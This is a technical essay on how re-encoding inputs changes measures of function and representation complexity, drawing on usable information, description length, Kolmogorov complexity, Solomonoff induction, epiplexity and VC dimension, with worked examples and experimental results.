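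H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to label y given input x, and ∅ means that f receives no input. Usable information is never negative because the family must allow predictors to ignore their input. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation, such as decrypting a message.

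For the integers from 0 to 7, let V be logistic regression, which turns a linear function of the coordinates into a probability. The usable information, in bits, is:

| Function | Binary | Gray code | Sorted | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mutual information is 1 bit in every cell. "Odd" scores 0 in Gray code because each Gray bit is 1 for exactly half of the odd numbers and half of the even ones, so no weight on any bit improves the prediction.

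The last column shows a weakness of the measure. With one-hot inputs, all three functions get the maximum score, although seeing 1, 3 and 5 gives a learner no information about 7. The definition uses the best predictor in V, regardless of how many examples a learner needs to find it.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) bases a complexity score on usable information summed over a network's layers. A visual feature counts as complex if a simple decoder can read it only from late layers. This score is less circular than one taken from the last layer alone, but it still depends on the input encoding.

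### The ranking can change with the number of labels

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compare measures by plotting a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labelled examples it was trained on. Validation loss is one point on this curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to that point. If the curves for two encodings cross, either measure can rank the encodings differently at different data sizes.

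Following one of their examples, each item is a string of ten random bits, and its label is the parity of a fixed subset of them that the learner does not know. One encoding provides all ten bits, while the other provides a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time. The learner is assumed to be ideal in both cases.

With the noisy bit, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, the entropy of a 90/10 choice, no matter how many labels came before. With the ten bits, a label needs no further information if its string is a sum, modulo 2, of earlier strings, because their labels then determine it. Otherwise the two possible labels are equally likely, and encoding the right one takes 1 bit. This can happen at most ten times, so the total never exceeds 10 bits.

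| Labels seen | Noisy bit: expected cost of next label | Ten bits: expected cost of next label | Noisy bit: total so far | Ten bits: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 7 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 14 | 10 |

The ten bits become the better encoding after 10 labels when measured by validation loss, but only after 22 when measured by description length. A neural network would probably need far more labels, because parities are hard for it to learn.

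Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in practice. They classified handwritten digits using raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs) trained on digits. With 60 labels, the autoencoder's features gave the lowest loss. With 31,936 labels, they gave the highest loss, and the features from the network trained on photographs gave the lowest. On the part-of-speech task, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 labels, and layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. So the ranking by description length can change with the amount of data, even though Voita and Titov found description length stable across probe settings.

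Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a loss ε that counts as solving the task. If L(i) is the expected loss after i examples, their two measures are

surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Neither measure depends on the size of the data set, provided that it is large enough to reach ε. If it isn't, the result is only a lower bound. But the ranking can depend on ε instead. In the parity example, with ε = 0.1 bits, the ten-bit encoding needs 13 examples and the noisy bit never reaches it. With ε = 0.5, the noisy bit needs no examples and the ten-bit encoding needs 10. Anyone using these measures has to choose ε explicitly.

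Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace ε with the test loss that the trained model actually reaches:

excess description length = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th label before the model trains on it. For the ten-bit encoding, this settles at 10 bits, exactly the number needed to pick out one subset from 1,024. For the noisy bit it is 0, since the ideal learner has nothing left to learn. Random labels also score about 0, so the measure is hard to interpret without the final loss. It depends on the starting parameters and the training method as well. That suits its purpose, which is to help distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model something new from fine-tuning that brings out an ability it already had.

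### Training a new decoder on frozen features

Gomezjurado Gonzalez found a similar dependence on data with learned features. The study took the encoder (the half of the transformer that reads the input) from a model trained for 500,000 steps on a single Collatz step in base 8, using 1,000 integers up to 10,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze this encoder and trained a new decoder (the half that writes the answer) on its features, then compared the result with decoders trained on a frozen random encoder and with networks trained from scratch.

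| Encoder | Accuracy after 18,000 steps with 1,000 training integers | Steps to 99% with 50,000 training integers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, then frozen | 96% | 5,000 and 6,000 |
| Random, frozen | 27% | 2,750 and 2,750 |
| Trained from scratch with the decoder | 37% | 1,500 and 1,500 |

With 1,000 integers, the trained features made the task much easier. With 50,000, the gap in final accuracy closed, and the decoder learned faster on random features than on trained ones. The trained encoder may have been at a disadvantage because it had been trained only on shorter numbers. All these runs used the same learning rate, and another might have suited the random encoder better.

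The 96% figure doesn't account for the encoder's training. The new decoder needed few examples because the encoder had already learned much of what the task required, and a complexity score based on the decoder alone would not include that earlier learning.

The features also kept improving after the original model had learned the task. In a single run, new decoders had 1,000 steps to learn from encoders saved at different times. They reached 33% accuracy with the encoder from step 10,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. The original model had begun to generalise at around step 44,000. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how simple their features make the task.

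### Baselines for a probe

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also trained linear probes to read two properties of a base-8 input n: its remainder after division by 16 and the leading digit of the next number in its Collatz sequence.

| Input to the probe | Remainder modulo 16 | Leading digit of the next number |
|---|---|---|
| The digits themselves, one-hot | 100% | 61% |
| Random encoder | 100% | 85% |
| Trained encoder | 100% | 99.5% |

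The last digit of n in base 8 gives its remainder modulo 8, and adding one bit of the digit before it gives the remainder modulo 16. Any encoder that keeps the digits and their positions readable will pass this test, so a perfect score is no evidence that training taught the network anything. But the leading digit of the answer depends on many input digits, and there the random encoder scores 24 points higher than the raw digits, and training adds about 14 more.

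A probe can recover part of the correct answer even when the network gets the answer wrong. Before fine-tuning, the language model Pythia-1.4B got no Collatz steps right, but a linear probe on the model's features read the last base-8 digit of the correct answer every time. That digit depends only on the last two digits of the input.

A probe result therefore needs several comparisons, all with the same probe and the same number of labels:

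- The raw input shows how much the original encoding already makes readable.
- An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much comes from mixing the inputs at random.
- Random labels, as in the control task of Voita and Titov, show how much the probe can learn by itself.
- Several data sizes show whether the ranking is about to change.

*Conditional usable information* builds a baseline into the measure:

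I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and Z)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines conditional usable information as the information about Y that features Z provide beyond a baseline B. If B is the one-hot digits and the model family V is the linear classifiers, the remainder modulo 16 scores zero for any features, because a linear classifier can already compute it from the digits. This fits with what *Data Checklist* (2024) observes, that features create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

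### Features are fixed only up to a linear map

Suppose that features h feed into a linear layer with weights W. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

The output is the same for every input, so the network's function determines these features only up to an invertible linear map. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such a map to a small network that classified digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs' features (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average, and only about eight of each input's ten nearest neighbours remained.

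| Measure computed on the features | Which invertible linear maps are sure to leave it unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Degree of the lowest-degree polynomial that fits | All |
| Information usable by all linear classifiers | All |
| Kernel norm, with a rotation-invariant kernel | Rotations and reflections |
| Cosine similarity | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Average description length, probe trained with SGD from Gaussian weights | Rotations and reflections |
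| Average description length, probe trained with Adam from identically distributed, symmetric weights | Reorderings and sign flips |
| Number of non-zero weights | Reorderings and rescalings of single features |

For example, if D shrinks one feature to a hundredth of its size, a linear probe needs a weight 100 times larger to use it. The best possible predictions stay the same, but the squared weight grows by a factor of 10,000, and gradient descent takes much longer to reach the larger weight. Voita and Titov trained their probes with Adam, so their description lengths are specific to the coordinates ELMo uses for its features.

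The choice of coordinates is arbitrary for a linear readout, but it can matter a great deal when a non-linear step comes next. ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so rotating the features first changes which combinations of them are set to zero. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and randomly rotated the values entering a layer's non-linear step. They then froze that layer and retrained the later ones, but the retraining could not undo the damage. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

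### Some features take up more room than others

A network can compute two things equally well but represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained fully connected networks on 32 input bits with two outputs. The easy output copied one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks got both right on every test input. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each output could account for:

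R² = 1 − E‖w·f(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the output's value, h(x) is the feature vector with its average subtracted, and w is the vector that gives the best fit. The easy output accounted for far more of the variation than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, while the network was learning the hard output. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, and almost no trace of the parity.

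This affects complexity measures that depend on scale. Suppose two labels, each 1 or −1, lie along perpendicular directions of the features and account for 90% and 10% of the variance. A linear probe can read both perfectly, but the squared weights it needs are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and 1/0.1 = 10. The second label therefore looks nine times as complex, though whitening the features would remove the difference.

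The difference is partly real, because parity is more complex than copying in terms of the input bits. But Lampinen and colleagues also found other causes. Outputs that were 1 in only 10% of the data took up less variance than outputs that were 1 in 50%. In transformers, outputs that the model produced earlier in a sequence generally took up more. Training the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. For networks trained this way, the gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, because a network can represent the parts of a parity computation in many ways. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that this count requires knowing all those patterns in advance, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

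The bias towards simple features also has exceptions. In one image experiment, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With moderate *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, fully connected networks trained with Adam slightly favoured the hard output.

Weakly represented features still affect the network's outputs. Lampinen and colleagues could flip one output on every test input, without affecting the other, by shifting the features along the direction for that output. The hard output needed a smaller shift, as expected from its smaller share of the variance.

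### The encoding behind a two-part description length

Marty and colleagues, who use two-part description length to predict which features a network will rely on, estimate the number of bits for the model from a learning curve:

L(p) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. A model that needs few examples therefore has a short description. The description length for a single feature, such as the shape of a digit, comes from training networks on data in which all the other features are shuffled.

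One of their experiments added a pattern of 32 binary pixels to the edge of each coloured digit. The pattern showed which of two colour schemes the image followed, so pattern and colour together gave the label. To use this clue, a network had to memorise up to 100 patterns for each scheme. The more patterns there were, the longer the networks relied on the digit's shape before switching. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed data sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

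These description lengths assume a particular encoding and learner. Each image was a list of 3,072 red, green and blue values, and the learner was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Reordering the coordinates is a symmetry of such a network, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the lengths on average. A convolutional network would give different lengths, and so would some other encodings. For example, adding one input for the colour scheme would lose no information, but the network would no longer have to memorise any patterns. The clue would then have a much shorter description, and the network should switch away from the digit's shape much earlier.

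The high correlation is good evidence that compression explains when these networks switch features. It doesn't show that a digit's shape is simpler than the patterns in any general sense, because the predictions and the observations both depend on the same pixels and the same kind of network. Some of the agreement is also expected, since the predictions come from how quickly that kind of network learns each feature separately.

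Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex solutions because the network's weights already contain some of the necessary structure. They did not test this, but Gomezjurado Gonzalez's frozen encoder is a small example. After 18,000 training steps on 1,000 integers, the new decoder that used this encoder was far more accurate than a network trained from scratch for just as long.

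## Looking for a measure that no encoding can change

Of the single-function measures discussed so far, only label balance and quantities computed from it stay the same under every lossless re-encoding. A counting argument shows that no more informative measure of a single function has this property. The remaining options are to count the complexity of the re-encoding itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does, or to measure a whole class of functions instead of a single one.

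### Functions that a re-encoding can turn into each other

Let f and g be Boolean functions of n bits. A lossless re-encoding that uses the same 2ⁿ strings is a permutation π of those strings, and it turns f into g if g(π(x)) = f(x) for every x. Such a permutation exists exactly when f and g output 1 on the same number of strings.

1. If π turns f into g, it sends every string that f labels 1 to a string that g labels 1, and likewise for 0. Distinct strings stay distinct, so the numbers must match.
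2. If both functions label k strings 1, pair the k strings that f labels 1 with the k strings that g labels 1, in any order. Pair the remaining strings in the same way. The pairing is a permutation that turns f into g.

A fully invariant measure must give f and g the same score whenever some permutation turns one into the other, so the score can depend only on k. On seven bits, k has 129 possible values, which limits the measure to at most 129 different scores for about 3 × 10³⁸ functions.

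Allowing fewer re-encodings leaves more to measure. The table counts the classes of three-bit functions that remain distinct under three sets of re-encodings.

| Inputs labelled 1 | Functions | Reordering and flipping bits | Invertible affine maps on bits | All permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
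| 5 | 56 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 28 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 256 | 22 | 10 | 9 |

Reordering or flipping the input bits doesn't change a function's degree or average sensitivity, so each measure is constant within a class but can differ between the 22 classes. An affine map, such as the change from binary to Gray code, makes each new bit a sum of old bits modulo 2, possibly flipped.

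Beyond label balance, affine maps preserve only whether four strings add up to 000 modulo 2. They can send any three strings to any other three, but four strings that add up to 000 will still do so after an invertible linear map, and after a flip, because four flips cancel. In 14 of the 70 balanced functions, the four strings that share a label add up to 000: the seven parities and their negations. Majority is not one of them, because 011 + 101 + 110 + 111 = 111. A measure that ignores affine maps can therefore separate majority from "odd", but not "odd" from "high" or bit parity.

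### The same limit in classification, search and inference

Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result about resemblance in 1969, the *ugly duckling theorem*. If every subset of n objects counts as a property, two different objects share a property when both belong to the subset. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the subset or not, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Among the integers from 0 to 7, 6 and 7 share 64 of the 256 properties, and so do 6 and 1. By this count, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other, and only weighting some properties more than others can change that.

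The same reasoning applies to kernels. A similarity score that stays the same under every permutation of the inputs can show only whether two inputs are identical, so it is no more informative than the one-hot kernel.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the corresponding condition for search in 2001. They considered algorithms that look for a high value of a function by evaluating it at one input after another, without repeats. All such algorithms do equally well on average over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. The eight three-bit functions that label a single input 1 form such a set, and every algorithm needs 4.5 evaluations on average to find the 1. If we read the inputs as integers and keep only the four functions with the 1 at an input from 0 to 3, the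 set is no longer closed. Searching upwards from 0 then takes 2.5 evaluations on average, while searching downwards from 7 takes 6.5.

In probabilistic reasoning, the best-known example of the problem is *maximum entropy*, a rule that picks the most evenly spread distribution consistent with the available information. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, apply it to an object about which nothing is known. If the language has only the word "colourful", the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and the language has a word for each, the probability becomes 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations has none of the three colours.

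Halpern and Koller call a procedure representation-independent if translating the information and the question into another representation never changes the answer. They prove that when the information only rules possibilities out, such a procedure can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. It can't assume by default that two propositions are independent, even when it has no information about either. If it also ignores irrelevant information, it reduces to logical entailment whatever the information is. A learner limited to logical entailment couldn't predict the labels of new inputs, because the labels of the training inputs don't logically imply them.

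These theorems leave room for a compromise. Halpern and Koller construct procedures that are unaffected by a chosen class of translations and still draw useful conclusions. The class could include translating "colourful" into "red, blue or green", but would exclude translating "red" into "sparrow". As *Measure Selection* (2013) observes, the outcome then depends on what counts as a change of representation. Someone has to make the same kind of choice when deciding which of the last three columns to use in the table of Boolean functions.

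### Charging for the encoder

Kolmogorov complexity allows any re-encoding that a program can carry out, but limits how much each one can change the score. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) when given x, and define K(e) the same way for an encoder e. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning each marks its own end, so one can follow another without a separator. Let g be the function after re-encoding, so g(e(x)) = f(x).

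1. A program for f can run e on x and then run g on the result. It follows that K(f) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + c, where c is the length of the instructions that join the two programs.
2. A program for g receives z = e(x) and has to recover x. It can run e on every string in turn until the output is z, and then run f. So K(g) ≤ K(f) + K(e) + c′.
3. Together, these give |K(f) − K(g)| ≤ K(e) + a constant.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states this inequality in general form: transforming any object with a program raises the object's complexity by at most the program's length plus a constant.

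Counting the encoder's complexity in the total makes it pointless to hide the answer in the encoder. For any balanced function f on seven bits, some permutation of the 128 strings turns f into the first bit, which has a very short program. By the first inequality, the encoder must then contain nearly all of f's complexity. There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷, or 2^124.2, balanced functions, and fewer than 2^L programs are shorter than L bits, so fewer than one in a thousand balanced functions can have a program shorter than 114 bits. Specifying a typical one takes about 124 bits, whether those bits go into the function or the encoder, compared with 128 for writing out the whole table of outputs.

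Counting encoders gives the same number. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of 128 strings takes log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits. But this encoder only has to send the 64 strings with label 1 to the 64 strings that begin with 1. The order within each half doesn't matter, so we can subtract 2 × log₂(64!) ≈ 592 bits, which leaves 124. For a function that labels only eight strings 1, the same calculation gives about 40 bits, plus a few to specify that there are eight.

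### Small charges for large changes

The bound is useful against encoders that contain the answer, but the encoders in real experiments are usually short programs. A few characters of Python can convert an integer from binary into the other codes.

| Encoding | Python expression | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | `n` | 1 |
| Gray code | `n^n>>1` | 6 |
| One-hot | `1<<n` | 4 |
| Sorted | `(1<<n)-1` | 8 |

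(The binary digits of each result give the code, apart from the order of the digits.)

"Odd" has about the same Kolmogorov complexity in Gray code as in binary, because the two versions differ by at most the length of one short expression, which doesn't grow with the length of the integers. The two versions differ greatly for a fully connected network, as the ninefold difference in their squared kernel norms suggested, and that gap grows as the integers get longer.

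For small functions, the constants are too large to ignore. The Python expression `bin(n).count('1')%2` computes bit parity in 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits per character, while the full table of a seven-bit function takes only 128 bits. By this standard bit parity isn't compressible, but in a language with a one-character command for parity it would be one of the simplest functions. The best-known experiments on simplicity bias use functions of this size, so the choice of language can determine which functions count as simple.

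### The choice of machine

The *invariance theorem* is the standard answer to this worry. Any universal computer can run a program written for another if it is first given a translator. An object's Kolmogorov complexities on two universal computers therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, a constant that depends on the two computers but not on the object.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the choice of universal computer can change a string's complexity. If a string s records a million coin tosses, the shortest program for s on an ordinary universal computer almost certainly has about a million bits. A second computer could output s when its input is 0, and pass the rest of its input to the ordinary computer when the first bit is 1. The second computer is also universal, and on it s has a complexity of one bit. The answer is hidden in the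 computer, as it was earlier in the encoder, but the complexity of s doesn't include the length of the computer's description.

The order of the choices therefore matters, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. If we fix two computers first, the complexities per symbol they assign to a sequence converge as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first, two computers chosen afterwards can assign it complexities that differ by any amount. The second case applies to a researcher with a fixed table of 128 outputs.

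*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) applies this to the choice between hypotheses. For any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some universal language gives them description lengths in that order. This remains true when the set includes only hypotheses consistent with a finite amount of data, however large. The languages themselves can't be ranked by simplicity either, because each is the simplest when the others are described in it.

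Müller tried to find an objective standard by asking how easily computers emulate each other. The artificial computer needs one bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the artificial one. This difference suggests a random walk from computer to computer. After a computer reads a random input bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, and the walk moves to that computer. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural computers would come up often and artificial ones rarely, and an average over all computers, weighted by those frequencies, would give a complexity that did not depend on any particular computer.

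He proved that no such frequencies exist. His counterexample is a chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which Mᵢ becomes Mᵢ₊₁ unless the next i bits are all 0. The step from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ therefore has probability 1 − 2^(−i). Multiplying these probabilities for all i gives about 0.289, which is the chance that a walk starting at M₁ follows the chain forever and never comes back.

A second proof explains why the attempt fails. Applying any computable permutation of the output strings to the output of every universal computer gives the same set of computers, with the same links between them. Stable frequencies would then have to give each string the same probability as its renamed version. Infinitely many strings would share one probability, which can only be zero. This extends the counting argument for Boolean functions to infinitely many strings, which have no label balance to distinguish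 them. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but renaming the outputs turns each of these sets into another that is just as good.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His example is a physicist describing the state of a gas, who can list either the positions or the velocities first. The theorems don't quite prove this conclusion, because they rule out only measures that treat all computable renamings alike, and a physicist may have reasons to prefer one way of writing down the state.

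### What Solomonoff induction adds

Mingard and colleagues connect the simplicity bias of neural networks to the work of Ray Solomonoff, who asked how likely a universal computer is to output a given string when its program is random. Short programs are more likely than long ones, so strings that short programs can output are more likely too. *Solomonoff induction* uses these probabilities as its prior (its degrees of belief before seeing any data) and updates them by Bayes' rule to predict the next symbols of a sequence. It learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate, which seems to justify a preference for simplicity.

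Sterkenburg argues that the preference for short programs is not what makes the method work. Suppose a predictor averages many others, giving predictor i a starting weight w(i). The probability ξ(x) that it assigns to a sequence x is a sum that includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x), where μᵢ(x) is the probability assigned by predictor i. So ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

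The left side is the total loss of the average, and the first term on the right is the total loss of predictor i. If w(i) is 1/1,024, the average loses at most 10 bits more than predictor i over the whole sequence, however long it is. This long-run guarantee requires only that every predictor has a positive weight. The sizes of the weights affect only how soon the average catches up, but that delay matters when data is limited, and it depends on the choice of computer.

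Solomonoff's method is also uncomputable, and so is any other method with the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most ½. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

Defenders reply that practical methods approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg answers that every computable predictor approximates it, given a suitable universal computer and a limit on computing time, so calling a method an approximation doesn't distinguish it from any other computable predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the two standard defences conflict. Defenders answer the objection that predictions depend on the choice of computer by saying that the predictions for different computers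 converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the ideal is uncomputable by using approximations, but different computable approximations don't always converge.

Sterkenburg accepts that random neural networks favour functions with low LZ complexity, and thinks this may be significant. But he rejects treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. That seems right, because re-encoding the inputs can reverse an LZ ranking while hardly changing Kolmogorov complexity.

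### Limits on computing time

Recovering x from e(x) by trying every string is easy with 128 strings and hopeless with 2¹²⁸. Kolmogorov complexity ignores the difference because it counts only the length of a program. Finzi and colleagues therefore restrict the programs to those that finish within a time limit T. Each program P has to compute the probabilities of a distribution over possible data X and to draw samples from it. The best program minimises

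|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is its length in bits and E is the average over the data. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second term the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited time can use, and time-bounded entropy captures what looks random to that observer.

The encoder bound also changes. Re-encoding the data raises the sum of the two terms by at most the length of a program that converts the data back, plus a constant, if the time limit increases by that program's running time. The bound now depends on the computation needed for decoding, which can be much greater than that needed for encoding. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can distinguish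 the result from n truly random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to fast programs, the string has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though k bits and a short program determine all of it.

Even the order of the data can matter. In ordinary information theory, describing X and then Y takes as many bits as describing Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails when computing time is limited and Y is a one-way permutation of X, which is lossless and easy to compute but hard to undo. They also tested the effect of order by training transformers on a large collection of chess games, with either the moves or the final position listed first. Putting the position first increased both the entropy and the epiplexity, although the difference vanished when the models had little computing power. They suggest that working back from a position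 to the moves forces a model to learn more about the board.

Another experiment shows that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to learn. A cellular automaton updates a row of cells by a fixed rule that looks at each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. Language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates.

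| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reaches the best predictions |
| 30 | High | Low | Makes no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps improving with more computation |

A time limit explains why encryption is worse for a learner than Gray code, but it doesn't explain why Gray code is worse than binary for learning "odd". Programs that convert between binary and Gray code are short and fast, so the total description length hardly changes. The definition also allows any program that runs quickly, however hard it is to find. If someone encrypts a data set with one fixed key, for example, the best program can contain the key.

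In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method takes the area under the loss curve above the final loss, much as Marty and colleagues do for description length. This estimate can change a lot between binary and Gray code, because it depends on what a network learns easily. The definition itself is nearly independent of such re-encodings, although it still requires someone to choose a universal computer. The loss-curve method also typically gives values several times larger than a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from samples generated by another, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

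### From single functions to classes

Statistical learning theory usually measures the complexity of a class of functions by its *VC dimension*. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

This number stays the same under every lossless re-encoding, provided that the function class is re-encoded to match. Suppose e re-encodes the inputs, and we replace each function h in the class with the function h′ for which h′(e(x)) = h(x). The new class produces exactly the same labellings on e(x₁), …, e(xₘ) as the old class did on x₁, …, xₘ, so it shatters the new inputs if and only if the old class shattered the old ones.

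Re-encoding preserves the relations between functions, so the counting argument for single functions doesn't make this measure trivial. For example, "high" and "odd" agree on four of the integers from 0 to 7 in every encoding. A class can have many such relations. The only property of a single function that every re-encoding preserves is its label balance.

In an experiment, however, the researcher usually changes the inputs but keeps the architecture, which then computes a different class of tasks. Linear classifiers on the integers from 0 to 7 are a small example.

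| Encoding | Tasks that a linear classifier can compute | VC dimension on the eight integers | Can it compute "odd"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 104 of 256 | 4 | Yes |
| Gray code | 104 of 256 | 4 | No |
| Sorted | 256 of 256 | 8 | Yes |
| One-hot | 256 of 256 | 8 | Yes |

Switching from binary to Gray code changes which tasks are in the class but not the class's capacity, while switching to one-hot inputs changes both. The VC dimension of a given class of tasks therefore doesn't depend on how the tasks are encoded, but the capacity of an architecture still depends on how its inputs are encoded.

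### Capacity, generalisation and a disputed theorem

Capacity is useful because it is linked to generalisation. A class has finite VC dimension exactly when, with enough examples, the training error of every function in it is probably close to its true error, whatever the distribution of the data. For a finite class, size alone is enough to bound the gap between these errors for a given number of examples. With 100 functions and 1,000 independent examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the two error rates differ by less than 6.5 percentage points for every function.

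Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the individual functions are simple. It would hold even if all 100 functions had very long descriptions. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) look simple, with only one parameter α, but used as classifiers they have infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

This kind of simplicity can't explain the success of modern networks. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals showed in 2017 that standard image networks could fit random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is far from simple. Yet the same networks generalised well when trained on the real labels. Noisy data make the problem worse. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors has a true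 error at least 10 percentage points above its training error, however much data it is trained on.

Many researchers have therefore turned to the simplicity of the individual function that a network selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity. They argue that researchers who offer these explanations call a property such as low norm or short description "simplicity" and rely on the name to suggest that the property must help.

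Defenders of a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity have the best reply. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson, which builds on 2024 work by Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson. Wilson argues that good generalisation requires a flexible class of functions and a preference for simple ones among those that fit the data. He supports this with a theorem that has a short derivation and does involve the description length of an individual function.

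1. Before seeing any data, choose a self-delimiting code that describes each function h in |h| bits. The numbers 2^(−|h|) then add up to at most 1.
2. For a single function, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on m independent examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Allow each function a failure probability of δ·2^(−|h|), and solve e^(−2mε²) = δ·2^(−|h|) for ε.
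4. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function that makes no training errors has these guarantees:

| Description length in bits | True error is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 26.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No guarantee |

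The theorem connecting short descriptions to good generalisation holds for every code chosen in advance, including one that gives a single bit to a highly irregular function. If that function then fits all 50,000 examples, it is very likely to be accurate on new data. The guarantee comes from singling out the function before seeing the data, whether or not anyone would call it simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related point about compression bounds for trained networks. They acknowledge that Lotfi and others obtained informative bounds for real networks in 2022. But such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. Lotfi and others attribute this to the structure of real data sets, while Sterkenburg and colleagues think the assumption that these functions are short needs an explanation.

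Both sides are partly right. If a trained network has a short description in a code fixed beforehand, the bound guarantees its accuracy without assuming that the world is simple, so the appeal to simplicity is more than wordplay. But the bound doesn't explain why a short description fits the data at all.

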